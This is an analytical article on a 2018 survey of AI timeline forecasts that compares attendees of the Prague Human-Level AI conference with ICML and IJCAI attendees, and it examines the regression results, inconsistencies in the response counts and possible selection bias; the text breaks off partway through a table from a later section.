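# AI Timelines in a 2018 Survey: Human-Level AI Conference Attendees Compared with ICML and IJCAI Attendees

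## The survey and the two groups it compared

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do most of the work that humans do for pay. Attendees of the Human-Level AI conference in Prague gave dates about half as far away as attendees of ICML and IJCAI did, two large conferences that had met in Stockholm the month before.

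Researchers call forecasts of this kind AI timelines. Policymakers want them because it takes years to prepare for a technology that could upend paid work, and surveys of specialists are one of the few ways to get them. But if two groups of specialists can differ by a factor of two, a survey's result depends a good deal on which conference's attendees take it.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, who all worked at Auburn University in the United States, posted the survey as a preprint in January 2019 and revised it that July. Gruetzemacher's dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, followed in July 2020. It presents the survey alongside interviews, bibliometric analysis and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Paradice was Gruetzemacher's doctoral advisor, and Lee sat on the dissertation committee. The journal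 article, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, came out in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in December 2020.

The preprint is about "transformative AI", meaning AI that could reshape society, and refers to the respondents as "experts". The article is instead about AI that displaces labor, and the respondents become "practitioners". The headline medians in the two abstracts match, apart from one rounded from 21.5% to 22%, so both versions report the same set of answers. "Practitioners" seems the safer word, given who could attend the Prague meeting.

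### Stockholm and Prague

ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has met every year since 1980 and is one of the three most prestigious venues in its field. IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, dates from 1969, covers AI more broadly, and accepts about a fifth of submitted papers or fewer. Both conferences are mainstream in the sense that publishing at either is an ordinary career goal for AI researchers in academia or industry.

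In 2018 ICML and IJCAI were both part of the Federated Artificial Intelligence Meeting, held in Stockholm on 10–19 July, along with smaller conferences on multi-agent systems, case-based reasoning and combinatorial search. According to IJCAI's call for workshop proposals, the larger conferences replaced their separate workshops with a joint programme on 13–15 July. ICML's *FAIM Federated Ticket Information* says that an ICML workshop ticket covered all the joint workshops on the Saturday and Sunday, and that a ticket to ICML's main conference also covered the main conference on multi-agent systems. It does not list IJCAI's main conference among the events covered. Still, the attendees mixed enough that it was reasonable for the survey to treat ICML and IJCAI attendees as one group, here called mainstream attendees, although this hides any difference between machine-learning specialists and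 the rest of the AI field.

The Prague meeting had a different character. Its full name was the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence, or HLAI, and it ran from 22 to 25 August. Besold (2018), in *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18*, presented it as the second of its kind, after one in New York in 2016. It joined three existing events, and ILLC's *The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence 2018*, an announcement from the University of Amsterdam's logic institute, gives the aims of each:

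- The AGI conference, in its eleventh year, takes its name from artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as general as a human's. Its stated purpose is to advance the creation of machines with general intelligence "at the human level and possibly beyond".
- The conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), in its ninth year, promised an informal brainstorming atmosphere and a place to publish ambitious ideas "regardless of their immediate practical value or solid empirical justification".
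- The Neural-Symbolic workshop (NeSy), in its thirteenth year, is about combining neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules.

Only the first of these has human-level AI as its declared goal. Someone who regularly attends NeSy might have come to Prague out of an interest in logic and have no particular view on when machines will match people. But the events were open to one another's attendees. According to the AGI Conference, its attendees could also take part in the BICA and NeSy events, and in joint workshops on the future of AI, its social and ethical implications, and investment in it.

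GoodAI, a Prague company that works on general AI, was the local host and added a "Future of AI" track, which the academic series did not have. Rosa (2018), who was GoodAI's chief executive, describes the track in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* as "aimed at a wider audience". The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník announced beforehand that the part for specialists would run from 22 to 24 August and the part for the general public on the 24th and 25th. According to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*, more than 500 people attended and more than 40 experts featured. A survey respondent at the conference could therefore be an AGI researcher, a logician, an investor or a curious Prague resident.

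The two groups were also not sharply separate because GoodAI lists representatives at the Prague conference from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Uber AI Labs and Facebook AI Research, whose staff also publish at ICML. The Prague attendees differed in their shared interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most of the field did not work on. Olga Afanasjeva, one of the main organisers, told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, that people working on narrow AI, systems built for one purpose, still greatly outnumbered those working on AGI, though she thought this was changing fast. Rosa, one of the hosts, told Czech reporters before the conference that he believed general AI was a matter of years or decades, according to Technický týdeník.

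### What the questionnaire asked

The survey asked about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay, including physical ones. AI could take over half of a nurse's tasks without replacing a single nurse. Read literally, the definition also gives a task that millions of people do the same weight as one that a few hundred do. "90% of human tasks" is therefore not equivalent to "90% of workers", though probably few respondents worked through this before entering a percentage.

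Respondents first estimated what percentage of human tasks AI could feasibly automate now, in five years, and in ten years.

The next set of questions fixed the share of tasks and asked for the date, using five scenarios. In the three narrow scenarios, many separate AI systems can together do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks as well as a typical human. In the two broad scenarios, a single AI system can do 90% or 99% of them as well as a typical human. For each scenario, respondents gave three numbers: the years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it had happened.

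Suppose someone answers 10, 25 and 70 years for the 90% narrow scenario. The middle number is that person's 50% forecast. The spread is the difference between the outer two, 60 years, which the authors used as their measure of uncertainty. Anything that can do 99% of human tasks can also do 90% of them, and a single system that meets a broad scenario also meets the narrow one, which allows a collection of systems. A consistent respondent should therefore never date a broad scenario earlier than the narrow one with the same percentage, and should date the 99% broad scenario no earlier than any other.

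The questions were about what AI can do, not whether employers would use it or what would happen to the workers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were less careful about this distinction in the highlights of their journal article, where they described the same forecasts as predictions of "90% labor displacement" and, in another line, of systems that "outperform" humans. The respondents had forecast that AI would match a typical human on a share of tasks, which is a lower bar than outperforming people and is different from displacing them.

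The questionnaire also avoided the term AGI, which matters a lot when comparing these two groups. For some attendees in Prague, AGI was the name of their own conference and research programme, while many people in Stockholm may have found the word vague or associated it with hype. If the survey had asked when AGI would arrive, a gap between the groups could have come from different understandings of the word, or from a reflex for or against it. It asked about a share of paid tasks instead, so both groups were estimating a date for the same condition.

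In the preprint, the authors also justified the scenarios by arguing that a researcher who works on narrow systems may foresee the technology needed for very large changes without imagining AI that recursively improves AI research, or a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The narrow scenarios let such a researcher answer from experience. The broad ones were deliberately closer to AGI, so the questionnaire still included the idea without using the word, and an attendee of the AGI conference would have recognised it at once.

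The wording of a question can change forecasts of AI timelines by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reported that researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years, but a 50% chance of automating all human jobs within 120 years, even though the two milestones sound nearly equivalent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the same wording for both groups, so a difference in phrasing can't explain the gap between them. The groups could still have interpreted a phrase such as "a typical human" differently.

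The survey also included two smaller sets of questions, the first on calibration and the last on computing power. The calibration questions tested how well people forecast by asking for the probabilities of events that the authors could later check. OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had reported earlier in 2018 that the computation used to train landmark AI systems was growing exponentially, and the survey asked how long this trend would continue. Respondents as a whole gave it a more than 75% chance of lasting ten more years. If every researcher had unlimited computing power, 51.2% said, the rate of progress would at least double.

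The authors took any answer above 5,000 years to a scenario question to mean "never" and excluded it from the numerical analysis. This keeps absurdly large numbers out of the statistics, but it means the medians describe only the people who expect the scenario to happen at some point. Suppose five people answer 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 years and two others answer "never". The median is 60 years if the "never" answers are counted as later than any date, but 40 if they are excluded. How much this affects the gap between the two groups depends on how many people in each group answered "never".

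### Who answered, and a contradiction in the counts

The authors approached attendees at random during the conferences and collected 406 email addresses. They sent each person a link to the survey, followed by two reminders. Half of them (203) responded, and 164 responses were complete, 119 from mainstream attendees and 45 from HLAI attendees.

Mainstream attendees make up almost three quarters of the complete responses, so any pooled figure is weighted towards the Stockholm respondents. The 45 respondents from Prague are less than a tenth of the 500 or more people who attended. Only seven respondents were women, according to the preprint. Its discussion of the calibration questions refers to "157 experts who completed the survey", seven fewer than the 164 complete responses. This may be the number left after some exclusions, but that isn't stated there.

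A more serious discrepancy concerns the share of recipients in each group who completed the survey. The preprint lists 286 addresses from the mainstream conferences and 120 from HLAI, but the completion rates it states do not follow from these counts.

| | Mainstream attendees | HLAI attendees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete responses | 119 | 45 | 164 |
| Addresses listed in the preprint | 286 | 120 | 406 |
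| Completion rate those addresses imply | 41.6% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| Completion rate the preprint states | 37.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Addresses that would fit the stated rates | 317 | 89 | 406 |

The last row is calculated from the response rates. If 119 complete responses are 37.5% of the addresses, there must have been 317 addresses, since 316 would give 37.7% and 318 would give 37.4%. If 45 responses are 50.6%, there must have been 89. These add up to 406, the same total as before, which a typing error in a percentage is unlikely to have produced. The authors seem to have divided the same 406 addresses in two different ways, then taken the listed counts from one division and calculated the rates from the other. By coincidence, both divisions give a rate of 37.5%, but for different groups, which makes the mismatch easy to miss.

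The numbers don't show which division is right. The abstracts of the dissertation and the journal article give no counts by conference, and no correction has come to light. The forecasts are unaffected, since the 119 and the 45 are the same either way, but the response pattern changes. The listed addresses imply that HLAI attendees were slightly less likely than mainstream attendees to finish the survey, while the stated rates imply that they were more likely to by 13 percentage points. A gap that large would matter if enthusiasm about human-level AI was part of why people answered.

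## How far apart the forecasts were

Taking all respondents together, the median 50% forecast was 10 years for the easiest scenario, 50% narrow, and 50 years for the two hardest. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors reported these pooled medians, in years from 2018:

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
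| 99% narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The means are much higher than the medians. For the 90% narrow scenario, the mean 50% forecast was 65 years and the median was 25, because a few people gave very distant dates. The mean for the 90% broad scenario was 61 years, earlier than for the narrow one, although no consistent respondent would expect the broad scenario first. This can happen because the authors left out "never" answers, which eight respondents gave for the broad scenario and six for the narrow one, so the two means cover slightly different people. Someone who put the narrow scenario 2,000 years away and answered "never" to the broad one would add about 13 years to the narrow mean and nothing to the broad mean.

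Of the 164 respondents, 15 answered "never" at least once. All 15 did so for both 99% scenarios, and five also did so for the 50% narrow scenario. Leaving these answers out has little effect on the pooled medians. Counting them as later than any date would move the median for a 99% scenario to about the 55th percentile of the remaining answers. The effect on the gap between the groups is harder to judge because the preprint has no breakdown of these answers by conference. If most of them came from Stockholm, where respondents gave later dates, leaving them out made the gap look smaller than it was.

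Later sources quote different pooled figures for the survey. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, gives 50 years for a 50% chance and notes that the type of expertise was significant. AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, lists 2046, 2074 and 2117 for the three probabilities and doesn't split them by conference. Those dates match the 99% broad scenario but come from a different calculation, in which the authors fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then took the median of the curves.

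In the journal article's abstract, Gruetzemacher and colleagues put a 10% chance of AI doing 99% of human tasks 15 years away, but the preprint gives 25 years for the narrow scenario and 30 for the broad one. The preprint's only 15-year figure for a 10% chance is for the 90% broad scenario, so the figure in the abstract may be mislabeled.

### The gap between the conferences

The preprint compares the groups using a separate regression for each scenario. It excludes seven respondents whose jobs it classes as non-expert, such as sales, human resources and journalism, which leaves 157 experts. Each regression used somewhat fewer people because "never" answers and a few inconsistent ones were also excluded.

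The regression estimates how a respondent's answer varies with conference, job role (graduate student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive or founder), region of residence and gender. The coefficient for HLAI measures how far an HLAI attendee's forecast differed from that of a mainstream attendee with the same role, region and gender. Adjusting for these traits removes any part of the gap that comes from the conferences attracting different mixes of, say, founders and students.

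For each scenario, the model used the logarithm of the 50% forecast and the logarithm of the spread. Taking logs keeps a handful of thousand-year answers from dominating the results. It also means that the model compares forecasts by ratio, so the difference between 10 and 20 years counts the same as the difference between 50 and 100.

For the 50% forecast, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors found the following. The last column is calculated from their coefficients.

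| Scenario | HLAI coefficient | p-value | HLAI forecast as a multiple of mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% narrow | -0.378 | 0.061 | 0.69 |
| 90% narrow | -0.676 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| 90% broad | -0.687 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 99% narrow | -0.624 | 0.002 | 0.54 |
| 99% broad | -0.774 | below 0.001 | 0.46 |

Undoing the logarithm turns the coefficient of -0.676 into a multiplier. With natural logs, that multiplier is e to the power -0.676, or 0.51. If the model predicts that a mainstream engineer would forecast 40 years for the 90% narrow scenario, it predicts about 20 for a similar engineer in Prague. The preprint doesn't state which logarithm the authors used, but they worked in the statistical language R, where the default is the natural one. Base 10 would make the HLAI forecasts only a fifth as long, which is hard to reconcile with the medians.

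"Half as long" is a fairly rough estimate. The p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the conference made no difference, and it also indicates the margin of error. For the 90% narrow scenario, a p-value of 0.002 implies a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.33 to 0.78. The true ratio is very unlikely to be one, which would mean no difference.

The difference between the groups is doubtful for the 50% narrow scenario. Its p-value of 0.061 is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and counts as significant only under the paper's threshold of 0.1. The interval runs from about 0.46 to 1.02, a range that includes both no gap and a halving. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether the groups were closer together on this scenario than on the others.

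The result is probably not a fluke of testing many variables at once. The conference coefficient passes the 0.1 significance threshold in all ten equations. These aren't independent confirmations, since the same people answered all the questions, but no other variable is nearly as consistent. Of the 90 other coefficients, 12 pass, and chance alone would produce about nine.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar regression on forecasts from researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in 2018. Respondents forecast when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a milestone close to the 90% narrow scenario. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from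 North America, although this difference was no longer significant once the model included features of the survey itself. The question format made a larger difference, with people asked for the number of years to a given probability giving timelines 57% shorter than people asked for the probability for a given number of years.

The gap between the Human-Level AI conference attendees and the ICML and IJCAI attendees is about as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found between asking for the number of years until a given probability and asking for the probability within a given number of years. The 2018 survey asked both groups for the number of years. That format produces shorter timelines, which is a reason to be careful with the dates themselves.

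### How much individuals differed

A factor of two between groups is compatible with a lot of overlap. The share of the variation that a regression accounts for is called R-squared, and for the 50% forecasts it ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 in the Gruetzemacher preprint. Conference, job role, region and gender together thus left at least 84% of the variation unexplained. (The preprint prints identical values for the two 99% scenarios, which looks like a copying error, but nothing in the table suggests that the real figures were high.)

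If the logged forecasts roughly follow a bell curve, the coefficient and p-value for the 90% narrow scenario imply that a typical respondent's answer differed from the model's estimate by a factor of about three. If an HLAI attendee and a mainstream attendee had the same role, region and gender, the mainstream attendee would give the earlier date about a third of the time, so the conference someone attended is a weak guide to their own forecast even though the group averages differed.

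### Whether HLAI attendees were more certain

The authors also concluded that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, and the journal article describes their forecasts as "shorter and more precise". The evidence is the second half of the regression, where the HLAI coefficients for spread are negative in every scenario, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.043.

The spread is measured in years, so it can shrink when someone expects the technology sooner, even if they are no surer of the date in relative terms. If someone's 10% and 90% forecasts are 10 and 70 years, halving both cuts the spread from 60 years to 30, but the 90% forecast is still seven times the 10% forecast.

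What would show greater relative confidence is a spread that shrinks by more than the 50% forecast does. The ratios in this table all follow from the coefficients that Gruetzemacher and his co-authors reported:

| Scenario | HLAI coefficient for spread | Spread, HLAI as a multiple of mainstream | 50% forecast, HLAI as a multiple of mainstream | First ratio divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
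| 50% narrow | -0.527 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 90% narrow | -0.855 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 90% broad | -0.705 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 99% narrow | -0.624 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 99% broad | -0.758 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1.02 |

For the three hardest scenarios, HLAI attendees' spreads were narrower almost exactly in proportion to their shorter forecasts. For the two easiest, their spreads were about 15% narrower than the shorter forecasts alone would explain. That could be a real difference in confidence, but the preprint doesn't test for it, and it is small compared with the halving. Most of the "less uncertainty" therefore restates the finding of shorter timelines. Dividing each person's 90% forecast by their 10% forecast, instead of subtracting, would have separated uncertainty from timeline length.

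### Respondents who gave 0% or 100% answers

Two of the four calibration questions were about self-driving cars, and one was about DeepMind's milestones. The fourth depended on the city. In Stockholm it was whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague it was whether anyone would use deepfakes to influence the coming American elections.

Some of these had no outcome yet when the authors wrote the preprint, so they tried a cruder check. They reasoned that nobody without inside information should give a forecast of 0% or 100%, and flagged the 41 of the 157 people who had done so at least once. They then reran the regressions with everyone included and the flag as an extra variable.

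The gap remains for the four larger scenarios, where HLAI forecasts are between 0.48 and 0.56 times as long as mainstream ones and no p-value is above 0.005. For the 50% narrow scenario, the ratio rises to 0.73 and the p-value to 0.116, which isn't significant even by the authors' lenient standard. The tables show that all ten p-values for HLAI went up, although Gruetzemacher and his co-authors wrote in the text that the check slightly reduced them.

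The tables also don't show that overconfident forecasters caused the gap in the easiest scenario. In the 90% narrow scenario, the overconfidence flag has a coefficient of only -0.001. Adding a variable with almost no effect to a regression on the same people should barely change the other coefficients, yet the HLAI coefficient moved from -0.676 to -0.645. R-squared also fell in several equations, which can't happen when a variable is added and the data stay the same. Either the second set of regressions covered slightly different respondents or one of the tables contains errors, so the rise from 0.061 to 0.116 may have little to do with the flag.

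The fourth question has a further problem. If people were more inclined to answer one of the two versions with 0% or 100%, the flag partly reflects which city a person was in, and so overlaps with the variable it was supposed to check. The authors called the results inconclusive and suggested testing the technique in a more carefully designed experiment.

### What changed between the preprint and the article

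Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the conference respondents attended had a statistically significant impact on all forecasts. They made a more limited claim in the later journal article, where they reported that the groups had similar forecasts for the current decade but that HLAI attendees gave significantly shorter timelines for "the more extreme" scenarios.

This describes the results better, though it may not be a retraction. "This decade" most likely refers to the questions about the share of human tasks that AI could do at the time, in five years and in ten years. The preprint gives only pooled medians for these questions (21.5%, 40% and 60%) and doesn't compare the conferences, so the article seems to add a finding. If so, the two groups roughly agreed on how much AI could do by 2028 but disagreed about how long the rest would take.

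The article also reports that HLAI attendees' median forecast for a 50% chance of AI being able to do 90% of human tasks was 15 years away, in 2033. The pooled median was 25 years away, in 2043. The ten-year difference understates the gap between the conferences, because the pooled figure includes the HLAI attendees.

Neither the article's abstract and highlights nor the abstract of Gruetzemacher's dissertation gives a median for mainstream attendees to compare with the 15 years. The preprint compares the groups' forecasts directly only in a graph, and only for the 99% broad scenario. Doubling the 15 years would not be a sound way to estimate the missing median, because the 15 years is an unadjusted median, while the regression's factor of two compares average logged forecasts after adjusting for role, region and gender.

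## How much of the gap selection could explain

AGI researchers could come to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do in at least three ways. One is selection, since the people who chose the field may have been those who already expected human-level AI soon. Another is influence, where people join with ordinary expectations and grow more optimistic because of their colleagues and the projects their careers depend on. The third is knowledge, since AGI researchers may have learned something about the path to general AI that a specialist in image recognition has no reason to know. All three could operate at once, but only knowledge is a reason to trust the dates given by the Prague attendees over those given by the Stockholm attendees.

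AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or their understanding of technological history. If optimists are more likely to enter AI, and more likely still to move into AGI, then AGI researchers will give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. This can happen without any of them being a biased forecaster. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that forecasters can be right on average while individuals err in both directions, and that a field that attracts only those whose forecasts are too early will still look optimistic.

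This argument applies only to forecasts based on personal judgment rather than on a procedure that others can check. The forecasts in the 2018 survey were of this kind, since respondents entered only numbers of years.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives another reason AGI researchers' forecasts may be too early. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and human-level AI is these researchers' own project. But they also work on the problems closest to it, so AI Impacts concludes that they may be "more biased but also more knowledgeable". AI Impacts says the same of AI researchers in general compared with everyone else. The mainstream attendees are therefore not a neutral baseline, and correcting the Prague forecasts to match theirs could leave a smaller bias of the same kind.

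In public predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers were typically about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats this gap as a probable upper limit on selection bias, because most of the other likely causes would also make AGI researchers more optimistic. By the same reasoning, selection could explain all of the factor-of-two gap in the 2018 survey, but no more than that. This reasoning fails if AGI researchers' knowledge makes them less optimistic, a possibility AI Impacts mentions. Someone who has spent ten years trying to build a general system may know better than anyone how hard it is. The selection effect would then have to be larger than the observed gap.

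The same dilemma comes up with the heads of AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes them as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI", but also says they can see the most of the next generation of systems and have been among the most right about recent progress. It suggests looking at a wider group of researchers to reduce selection effects. That probably works, but the wider group also knows less about the newest systems.

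### What one survey can't separate

*HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018), an attendee's account of the Prague meeting, gives some idea of what influence or knowledge might have looked like there. It describes four days of talks on ideas that might lead to general intelligence. According to the report, nearly everyone agreed that the current form of deep learning, the already dominant method of training large neural networks on data, lacked some key ingredients. The attendee took this as a sign that AGI was further away than deep learning's successes made it seem.

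So a shared outlook did exist, but on its own it should have lengthened timelines. If the survey's respondents shared it and still gave dates half as far away, they must have expected someone, perhaps themselves, to supply the missing ingredients fairly soon. Either real inside knowledge or too much optimism about their own projects would lead researchers to expect that.

The mainstream attendees were also exposed to such ideas. In *IJCAI 2018*, an editorial on the Stockholm meeting, Gams (2018) called "real AI" one of the meeting's major themes and wrote that most AI researchers thought general AI was possibly ten years away. The survey's respondents gave far more cautious forecasts, so his impression is a poor guide to researchers' timelines, but people were clearly discussing the subject at both meetings.

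There is also reason to doubt that the people around someone, or the information they have, determine their views on timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The wide disagreement within each group in 2018 is consistent with this. Influence and knowledge could still have shifted a group's average without making its members agree.

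Surveying each person once can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict that HLAI attendees will give earlier dates. If selection is responsible, the gap should already exist when people enter the field. Under the other two explanations, it should grow as they spend time there, and if the cause is knowledge, forecasts of earlier dates should also turn out to be more accurate. Testing this would require a record of what people believed before they joined, repeated surveys of the same people, and enough time to score the forecasts.

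### A worked example of selection

A single survey does allow a check on whether selection is strong enough to matter. To illustrate with invented inputs, suppose AI researchers' 50% forecasts have a geometric mean (the average taken on a log scale) of 40 years, and the natural logs of the forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of researchers then give a date between 15 and 109 years away, which is slightly less disagreement than the survey's regressions imply.

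Suppose that a new field recruits only from the half of researchers with the shorter forecasts, and that its members know nothing the others don't. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is 0.80 standard deviations below the mean, so the typical forecast in the new field is 40 × e^(-0.80), or about 18 years. If the new field takes 5% of all researchers, the typical forecast among the rest rises only to about 42 years, so nearly all of the distortion is in the new field.

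The ratio of 18 to 40 is 0.45, a slightly larger gap than any in the survey, where HLAI forecasts were between 0.46 and 0.69 times as long as mainstream ones. But no real field has an entrance exam on timelines, so it's worth trying weaker kinds of selection on the same invented researchers:

| How the field recruits | Typical forecast of members | Ratio to all researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the shorter half | 18 years | 0.45 |
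| Three quarters from the shorter half | 27 years | 0.67 |
| Only from the shorter half, but beliefs at joining correlate 0.5 with present ones | 27 years | 0.67 |
| From everyone, but doubling a person's forecast makes them 38% less likely to join | 20 years | 0.50 |

If three quarters of recruits came from the half with shorter timelines, selection could explain the gap on the 50% narrow scenario but not a halving of timelines. The same is true if people often change their minds after joining. The last row is the most realistic, and it does produce a halving. It requires someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years to be only 2.6 times as likely to join as someone who expects it in 80, which seems entirely believable for a field named after that goal.

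A strict cut-off would also make members agree with one another much more than other researchers do, since it removes everyone with a long forecast, whereas gradual selection would leave the amount of disagreement unchanged. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors tested whether the spread of answers in each of the five scenarios varied with respondents' characteristics, and found a sign of this in only one. This is weak evidence against a strict cut-off, but they don't say which scenario or characteristic was involved.

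Selection could therefore have produced the whole gap, but the example doesn't show that it did. One could also invent reasonable inputs for influence or knowledge that give a factor of two.

### Who agreed to answer

Selection can also happen within a survey. The researchers collected email addresses only from attendees who agreed to take part, and they don't report how many declined. The completion rates are contradictory and cover only people who had already agreed.

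Non-response among those people is unlikely to have created the gap alone. Suppose the typical forecast was 20 years among Prague respondents and 40 among Stockholm respondents, but the two conferences didn't really differ. If 37.5% of the Prague addresses led to a complete response, the people behind the other addresses would need a typical forecast of about 61 years, three times that of those who finished. At the stated rate of 50.6%, they would need about 81 years. Non-response could easily have added to the gap, though, or hidden some of it if the missing people in Stockholm were the sceptics.

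Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, faced the same problem with a survey in 2012 and 2013. They worried that sceptics wouldn't reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out what non-respondents thought, they randomly chose 28 of them, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three then replied. The two highly cited authors gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the conference participant gave a later one. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry, but three replies were too few to provide much evidence.

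Müller and Bostrom didn't follow up with attendees of the AGI conferences, a group they thought "already biased in the opposite direction". That group also had the highest response rate, 65% against 29% for the highly cited authors, perhaps partly because Müller and Bostrom had hosted the meeting and the attendees knew them. But if AGI enthusiasts are generally more willing to answer such questionnaires, the stated response rates for 2018 are the more plausible ones, and the Prague sample may over-represent enthusiasts.

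### "Never" answers, timing and a small group

Excluding the 15 people who answered "never" to a 99% scenario could matter more than non-response, because the HLAI group is so small. The estimates here count "never" as later than any date and use the scatter from the worked example. If all 15 were mainstream attendees, including them would raise the mainstream median by about 20%, and an HLAI forecast half as long as the mainstream one would become 0.42 times as long. Excluding them would then have made the gap look smaller than it was. If all 15 were HLAI attendees, a third of that group, including them would nearly double the HLAI median and almost eliminate the gap.

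People who chose to attend a conference on human-level AI probably didn't answer "never" more often than the ICML and IJCAI attendees did. If the two groups had answered "never" equally often, the ratio would hardly change. Only six people answered "never" in the 90% narrow scenario, and even if all six were HLAI attendees, the ratio would rise only from 0.51 to about 0.62. Excluding these answers therefore can't explain the gap in that scenario, and in the 99% scenarios it is more likely to have hidden part of the gap than to have created it. A count of "never" answers by conference would settle the question.

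Timing is a minor concern. The two rounds were about six weeks apart, and anything that happened in AI between them could have affected only the Prague answers. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but OpenAI released ChatGPT during that year, and nothing comparable happened in the summer of 2018.

With only 45 HLAI respondents, a cluster of like-minded people could also shift the group's typical forecast a lot. If ten of them were colleagues who all answered five years and the other 35 typically answered 30, the typical forecast would be 20. The p-values don't account for this because they were calculated as if each respondent were an independent draw. Some clustering is likely, since the local host was a company working on general AI, though the preprint doesn't list respondents' employers.

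### What the controls rule out

The regression adjusts for job role, region and gender, so the gap can't simply reflect a larger share of founders or Europeans in Prague. But the categories are broad enough that a "researcher" could be designing a general cognitive architecture or improving speech recognition, and the views of those two groups would be the most useful to compare.

The survey didn't cover respondents' research topics, their years in the field, or what they believed before entering it. The analysis also doesn't separate people who came to Prague for the AGI conference from those who came for the logic workshop or the public track. If many of the 45 Prague respondents had no strong connection to AGI, the difference between committed AGI researchers and the mainstream may be larger than the survey measured.

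The survey data might still partly separate selection from influence or knowledge. The questionnaire asked for each respondent's name, employer and job title, so the authors could look up publications and work out who did AGI research and for how long. A gap just as wide among newcomers as among veterans would point to selection, while a gap only among veterans would suggest influence or knowledge, unless the doubters had already left the field.

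### What pooling hides

Whatever caused the gap, the combined result depends on how many respondents came from each group. HLAI attendees gave 27% of the complete responses but made up roughly 7% of total attendance, based on GoodAI's count of over 500 people in Prague and Gams's figure of about 7,000 across all the joint events in Stockholm. The Stockholm figure includes three smaller conferences that the survey didn't cover. But *IJCAI-18 in Stockholm*, a post by one attendee, puts registrations for IJCAI alone at 2,500. Even if ICML had attracted nobody else, the HLAI share of attendance would be about 17%, still below 27%.

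The effect on the pooled forecast is moderate. If typical forecasts were 20 years among HLAI attendees in Prague and 40 among ICML and IJCAI attendees in Stockholm, the pooled forecast would be 33 years with HLAI attendees given 27% of the weight, and 38 years with them given 7%. Attendance isn't necessarily the right basis for weights, since anyone who believes that AGI researchers know more would give them more weight. AI Impacts sees the same problem in the forecasting literature as a whole. About 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular, who are a small part of the field.

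Later summaries of the 2018 survey mostly don't distinguish between attendees of the different conferences. The table in AI Impacts' list of surveys has a separate row for each of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, and separate dates for the AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts in another survey. The 2018 survey has a single row, which names all three conferences and gives 2074 as the date for a 50% chance, but doesn't show that their attendees disagreed.

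In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about a 2022 forecasting tournament, Hadshar gives 2068 instead. This is 2018 plus the raw median of 50 years for the 99% scenarios, whereas AI Impacts uses a curve-based figure. The post lists 2068 beside dates of 2060 and 2061 from two other surveys and describes the range as the view of "ML [machine-learning] experts", for comparison with the later dates from the tournament's forecasters. The 2018 survey has the latest date of the three, although more than a quarter of its respondents came from a conference on human-level AI and expected human-level AI much sooner than the rest.

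## What other surveys and later events show

Attendees of AGI conferences had given early dates before 2018. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), by which they meant machine intelligence able to do most human professions as well as a typical human or better. These are the median years the groups gave for three probabilities of its existing:

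| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
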